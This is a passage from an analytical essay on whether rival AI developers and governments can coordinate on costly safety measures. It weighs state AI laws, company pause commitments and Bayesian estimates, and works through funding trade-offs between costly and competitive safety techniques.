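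Legislators mostly copied the easier part. Christiano thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, but he was counting on developers to pause when their safeguards were clearly inadequate. The American state laws don't require such a pause, although the EU Code of Practice contains a version of the requirement. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. He takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and another "for real". A separate document may be sensible when a breach can lead to a fine, but a law requiring companies to follow their published policy may then not cover their most ambitious promises.

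### The case that the record settles little

None of these people argues in full that the record is uninformative, but several make part of the argument. METR helped design the first company frameworks, and its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described them as a first step that safety-minded developers could take themselves and predicted that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. When the company dropped its promise to do so, people who had expected little from such promises had no reason to change their minds.

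They also argued that if Anthropic's problem was collective action, then by its own logic it should have pushed harder for regulation than it seemed to. They allowed that the political environment made this difficult. Still, the lack of a demanding federal law by early 2026 is weak evidence about what would happen if a leading developer pressed for one as hard as it could.

Christiano thought in 2023 that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk more than company policies could. He considered such a pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious danger, and that evidence was arguably missing before July 2026. If he was right, governments would have failed to coordinate in those years even if they were able to once the danger was clear.

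Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour a halt for reasons that do not depend on the record. They compared four strategies and preferred "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, their analysis implies that this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. Someone who accepts this could work on coordination even if they thought it unlikely to succeed, because they would think the alternatives worse.

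Supporters of coordination who dismiss the record risk explaining away any failure as an unfair test. To avoid this, they need to say in advance what would count against their view. A reasonable test would be a bill that requires a working safeguard with a measured cost, proposed after clear evidence of danger and backed by at least one leading developer. If legislators rejected several such bills, supporters would struggle to keep blaming the circumstances.

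### Whether earlier outcomes predicted later ones

Karnofsky published his account in February 2026, less than five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so we can compare what he expected from the earlier record with what happened next. He expected regulators to find it much easier to require what developers already do than something new, though he warned that this might not last. His expectation has mostly held so far. The White House accord and the new state laws rely on testing, reporting and audits. Outside audits go beyond what some companies were doing, but no American law has required a developer to hold back a model until it is safe.

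He also did not believe that any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. Strictly speaking, that has not been disproved, since OpenAI paused because of its own incidents and Anthropic's six-week delay went beyond what its policy required. But few readers of his post would have expected both companies to hold back training within the year. The earlier record was a better guide to what governments would enact than to what companies would do after an embarrassing accident.

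It was a poor guide to what developers would ask for. Amodei had already proposed in June, before the attack, that the government be able to block dangerous releases, so the incidents may not fully explain his change of position. More capable models may have influenced him as much as the accidents did. If so, requests for binding limits could persist after public attention fades.

The February rewrite also removed what might have been the most informative test. Nine months later Anthropic told investors that it had met its revised threshold for automating research. Under the old policy it would probably have had to pause, invoke the exception that applied when rivals were careless, or argue that it was still some way from the old threshold. Any of these would have revealed more about the company's willingness to make a large sacrifice for safety than its current programme of work does.

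### How many separate outcomes there are

The Trump administration was a common cause of many of the disappointing outcomes. It opposed Utah's bill, preferred a voluntary accord to a federal law, and helped create the political climate that Anthropic cited when it rewrote its policy. European governments that wanted lighter rules worried partly about the American reaction. These outcomes therefore provide less evidence than the same number of decisions in unconnected countries. Even New York's RAISE Act is partly linked to SB 53, because the governor insisted on bringing the two texts closer together.

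The encouraging outcomes overlap in the same way. The employees' letter, the embedded evaluators, the accord and California's lawsuit all came within about four months of the attack on Hugging Face, and several of them might not have happened without it.

Two outcomes deserve more weight because they don't fit these patterns. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before Trump's second term began, so Trump's administration can't have been the cause. The EU kept its duties for general-purpose models while politics was turning against regulation, so their survival is more surprising than it would have been in 2023.

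A shared cause also means the outcomes could change together. A new president or a much worse accident might improve the prospects of a federal law, state laws and an international agreement at the same time. Even a long list of failures therefore doesn't justify putting the chance of coordination over the next decade very close to zero.

### Why a costly bill fails

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, but it did not name a technique that would make a dangerous model safe. It may have failed because the possible cost was too high, in which case researchers should look for cheaper techniques. Or it may have failed because legislators will accept a high cost only when they know what safety it would provide, and nobody could tell them. In that case, researchers should develop and test the expensive technique so that a legislature has something to require.

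The second explanation is plausible for the most demanding safeguards, such as security against the most capable states or replacing agents with Scientist AI. Nobody had a finished version of these to offer, and a law can't usefully order developers to install a safeguard that doesn't exist. Karnofsky writes that it is very uncertain how large the risks from misaligned superintelligent systems are and how to reduce them.

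Gaps in the science don't explain everything the states removed. California also cut SB 53's maximum fine and dropped its audits. Keeping the larger fine required no scientific advance, and auditors could have started by simply checking whether a company had followed its own policy. Cost and industry pressure must have played some part.

Weak evidence of danger may also have been an obstacle, since even Anthropic could not show that the biological risk from its models was high. If it was the main obstacle, research that measures danger could help coordination more than a cheaper or stronger safeguard would. No state bill required a particular tested safeguard with a known cost, so the record can't show which explanation is right.

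### An update by Bayes' rule

We can use Bayes' rule to see how much these judgements matter. The rule multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose there are three possibilities. Coordination among rivals might be unable to absorb even a delay of a few weeks. It might absorb delays of weeks but not a lasting loss of capability, such as giving up agents. Or it might absorb both. The percentages below are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

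| | Neither | Weeks only | Weeks and lasting losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that modest duties become law and survive | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that governors and developers refuse open-ended duties | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that developers ask for binding limits | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Probability after all the evidence | 21% | 63% | 16% |

For the first column, the product is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.0384. The other two products are 0.1152 and 0.0288, and all three add up to 0.1824. Dividing each by that total gives the bottom row.

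The probability that coordination can absorb weeks of delay (the sum of the last two columns) rises from 60% to 79%. The same evidence lowers the probability that it can absorb lasting losses from 20% to 16%.

The survival of modest laws raises the probability that coordination can absorb some safety costs, because those laws would be unlikely to survive if it could absorb none. It doesn't show that coordination can absorb more than costs measured in weeks, since modest laws would be just as likely to survive whether or not rivals could also bear a lasting loss. Refusals of open-ended duties lower the probability that coordination can absorb much more, because they are expected if it stops at weeks and more surprising if it doesn't.

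The calculation counts the refusals as one piece of evidence. Treating the veto of SB 1047, the changes to the RAISE Act and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause as three independent results would mean using the third row three times. The probability for lasting losses would then drop to about 4%, while the probability for weeks would still be 76%.

Someone who thinks governors and developers refused open-ended duties because no technique had been proven would instead raise the 40% in the third row to 70%. On that view, they would probably have refused even if they were capable of accepting a lasting loss. The change puts the probability for lasting losses at 25%, slightly above where it started, and the probability for weeks at 81%.

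With these starting figures, the estimate for delays of weeks hardly depends on these disputes, staying between 76% and 81%. The estimate for lasting losses ranges from 4% to 25%, because it depends heavily on how many separate refusals there were and why they happened. People who think the record undercuts coordination and people who think it settles little could therefore agree about short delays and still disagree widely about techniques like replacing agents.

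### Choosing between two techniques

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two research projects. The first would produce a costly technique that removes 40% of a risk, but developers will use it only if coordination holds. The second would produce a competitive technique that removes 10% whether or not developers coordinate. If p is the chance that coordination holds, the costly technique removes 0.4p of the risk on average, so it removes more than the competitive technique when p is above 25%.

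In the Bayesian example, if the costly technique needed only a few weeks of delay, p would be 79% and the average reduction about 32%, more than three times that of the competitive technique. If it needed a lasting loss of capability, p would be 16% and the average reduction about 6%, so the competitive technique would be better. If we assume that bills failed for lack of a proven technique, p would be 25% and the two techniques would be nearly tied.

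These figures generously assume that someone will arrange coordination whenever it can absorb a cost. If the chance of that were only 50%, p would fall to 39% for the delay and 8% for the lasting loss. Research that causes only the short delay would still be worth funding. That delay might not even require an agreement, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each accepted delays of weeks on their own.

The example also favors the competitive technique by assuming that every developer would adopt it. Companies do not always adopt even cheap safety measures, and the White House signatories neglected rewards for reporting flaws. If only the developers responsible for 70% of the risk adopted the competitive technique, it would remove 7% of the risk, and the costly technique would be better whenever p exceeded 17.5%.

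#### If research makes the technique cheaper

The funder may be wrong to assume that the technique will stay expensive. If further research has probability r of making it cheap enough for a developer to adopt alone, developers will use it with probability r + (1 − r)p. With p at 16%, this reaches 25% when r is about 11%, so even a fairly small chance of such a cost reduction would make the costly project the better one.

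Anthropic's classifiers are an example of such a fall in safety costs, and the safety costs of using a non-agentic system to screen an agent's actions might fall in the same way. Research is much less likely to remove the disadvantage of having no agent at all.

A project can also produce a weaker version for use when coordination fails. Suppose the full technique removes 40% of the risk and the weaker version removes 5%. If p is the probability that coordination succeeds, the average reduction is 0.05 + 0.35p, which exceeds the competitive technique's 10% when p is above about 14%. With p at 16%, the project narrowly beats it, at 10.6%. This is a good reason to prefer research such as Scientist AI, which could serve as a guardrail first and replace agents only if governments or rivals agreed to it.

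#### If only some developers coordinate

An agreement can reduce risk even if some developers don't join. Suppose five developers each account for a fifth of the total risk, and the costly technique would remove 40% of that total if all five adopted it, or 24% if only three did. With a 20% chance that all five adopt it and a 30% chance that only three do, the average reduction is about 15% (0.2 × 40% + 0.3 × 24%). A funder who ignored the partial agreement would estimate 8%.

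The three careful developers may lose customers to the other two. If that cut their share of the risk from 60% to 40%, the average reduction would be about 13%, which is still better than the competitive technique.

For some measures, a partial agreement could be worse than no agreement. Christiano thought pausing large training runs only in the West would have ambiguous effects if chip production continued. Development might move to places with laxer rules, and developers could later use the extra hardware to catch up faster. If a partial agreement raised the risk by 5% instead of reducing it, the average reduction in this example would fall to 6.5%, and the competitive technique would be better.

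An agreement can also collapse after a few years. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times faster, so a race that resumed after a building boom could be more dangerous than the original one. Plan A therefore puts kill switches in the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, it suggests that the United States build its data centres in Mongolia and China build its in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. A safety technique that keeps working after an agreement ends deserves more funding than one that helps only while everybody complies.

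#### If the technique has to be ready in time

Political opportunities can be brief, and in two cases governments used what was already available. The White House accord came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, which left time to promise audits but not to invent a new safeguard. SB 53 made company frameworks a legal duty about two years after Anthropic published the first one.

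Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious opportunity in the next four years, equally likely in each year, and the costly technique takes two years to develop. If the funder starts now, the technique will be ready for an opportunity in the third or fourth year, so p is 20% and the average reduction is 8%. If more money cut development to one year, p would be 30% and the average reduction 12%. A funder who waited for the opportunity before starting would almost certainly be too late.

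Having the technique ready may also make coordination more likely, because legislators would know what they were requiring and how much it would cost. If a finished technique raised p from 20% to 30%, that alone would change the choice. Amodei's proposal to halt training until safeguards catch up would strengthen this effect, because under such a law, adopting an expensive technique could be a developer's quickest way to resume training.

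### Raising the chance of coordination and splitting the money

A funder can also try to increase p directly. Plan A needs inspectors to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or only answering customers' questions. Kokotajlo thinks limiting the bandwidth between chips would make this possible, because training would become extremely inefficient while the centre could still serve customers in private. If research on such checks raised p by 10 percentage points, it would add 4 points to the average reduction from the costly technique. That is less than the competitive technique's 10 points, but better verification would also help every other technique that needs an agreement.

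Greenblatt takes both approaches. He advised concentrating on what companies can do with little outside support, but he is also one of the people behind Plan A, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The two positions are consistent if the first few researchers in a neglected field achieve more than the hundredth researcher in a crowded one.

In the funding example, suppose half the budget buys 70% of either project's benefit, because researchers do the most promising work first. Splitting the money evenly would then produce a competitive technique that removes 7% of the risk and a costly one that removes 28% of whatever remains. If p is only 16%, this split would reduce risk by about 11% on average, compared with 10% from spending everything on the competitive technique and 6% from spending everything on the costly one. So a funder who doubts that rivals will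 ever accept a lasting loss of capability could still have good reason to fund some research that depends on their doing so.
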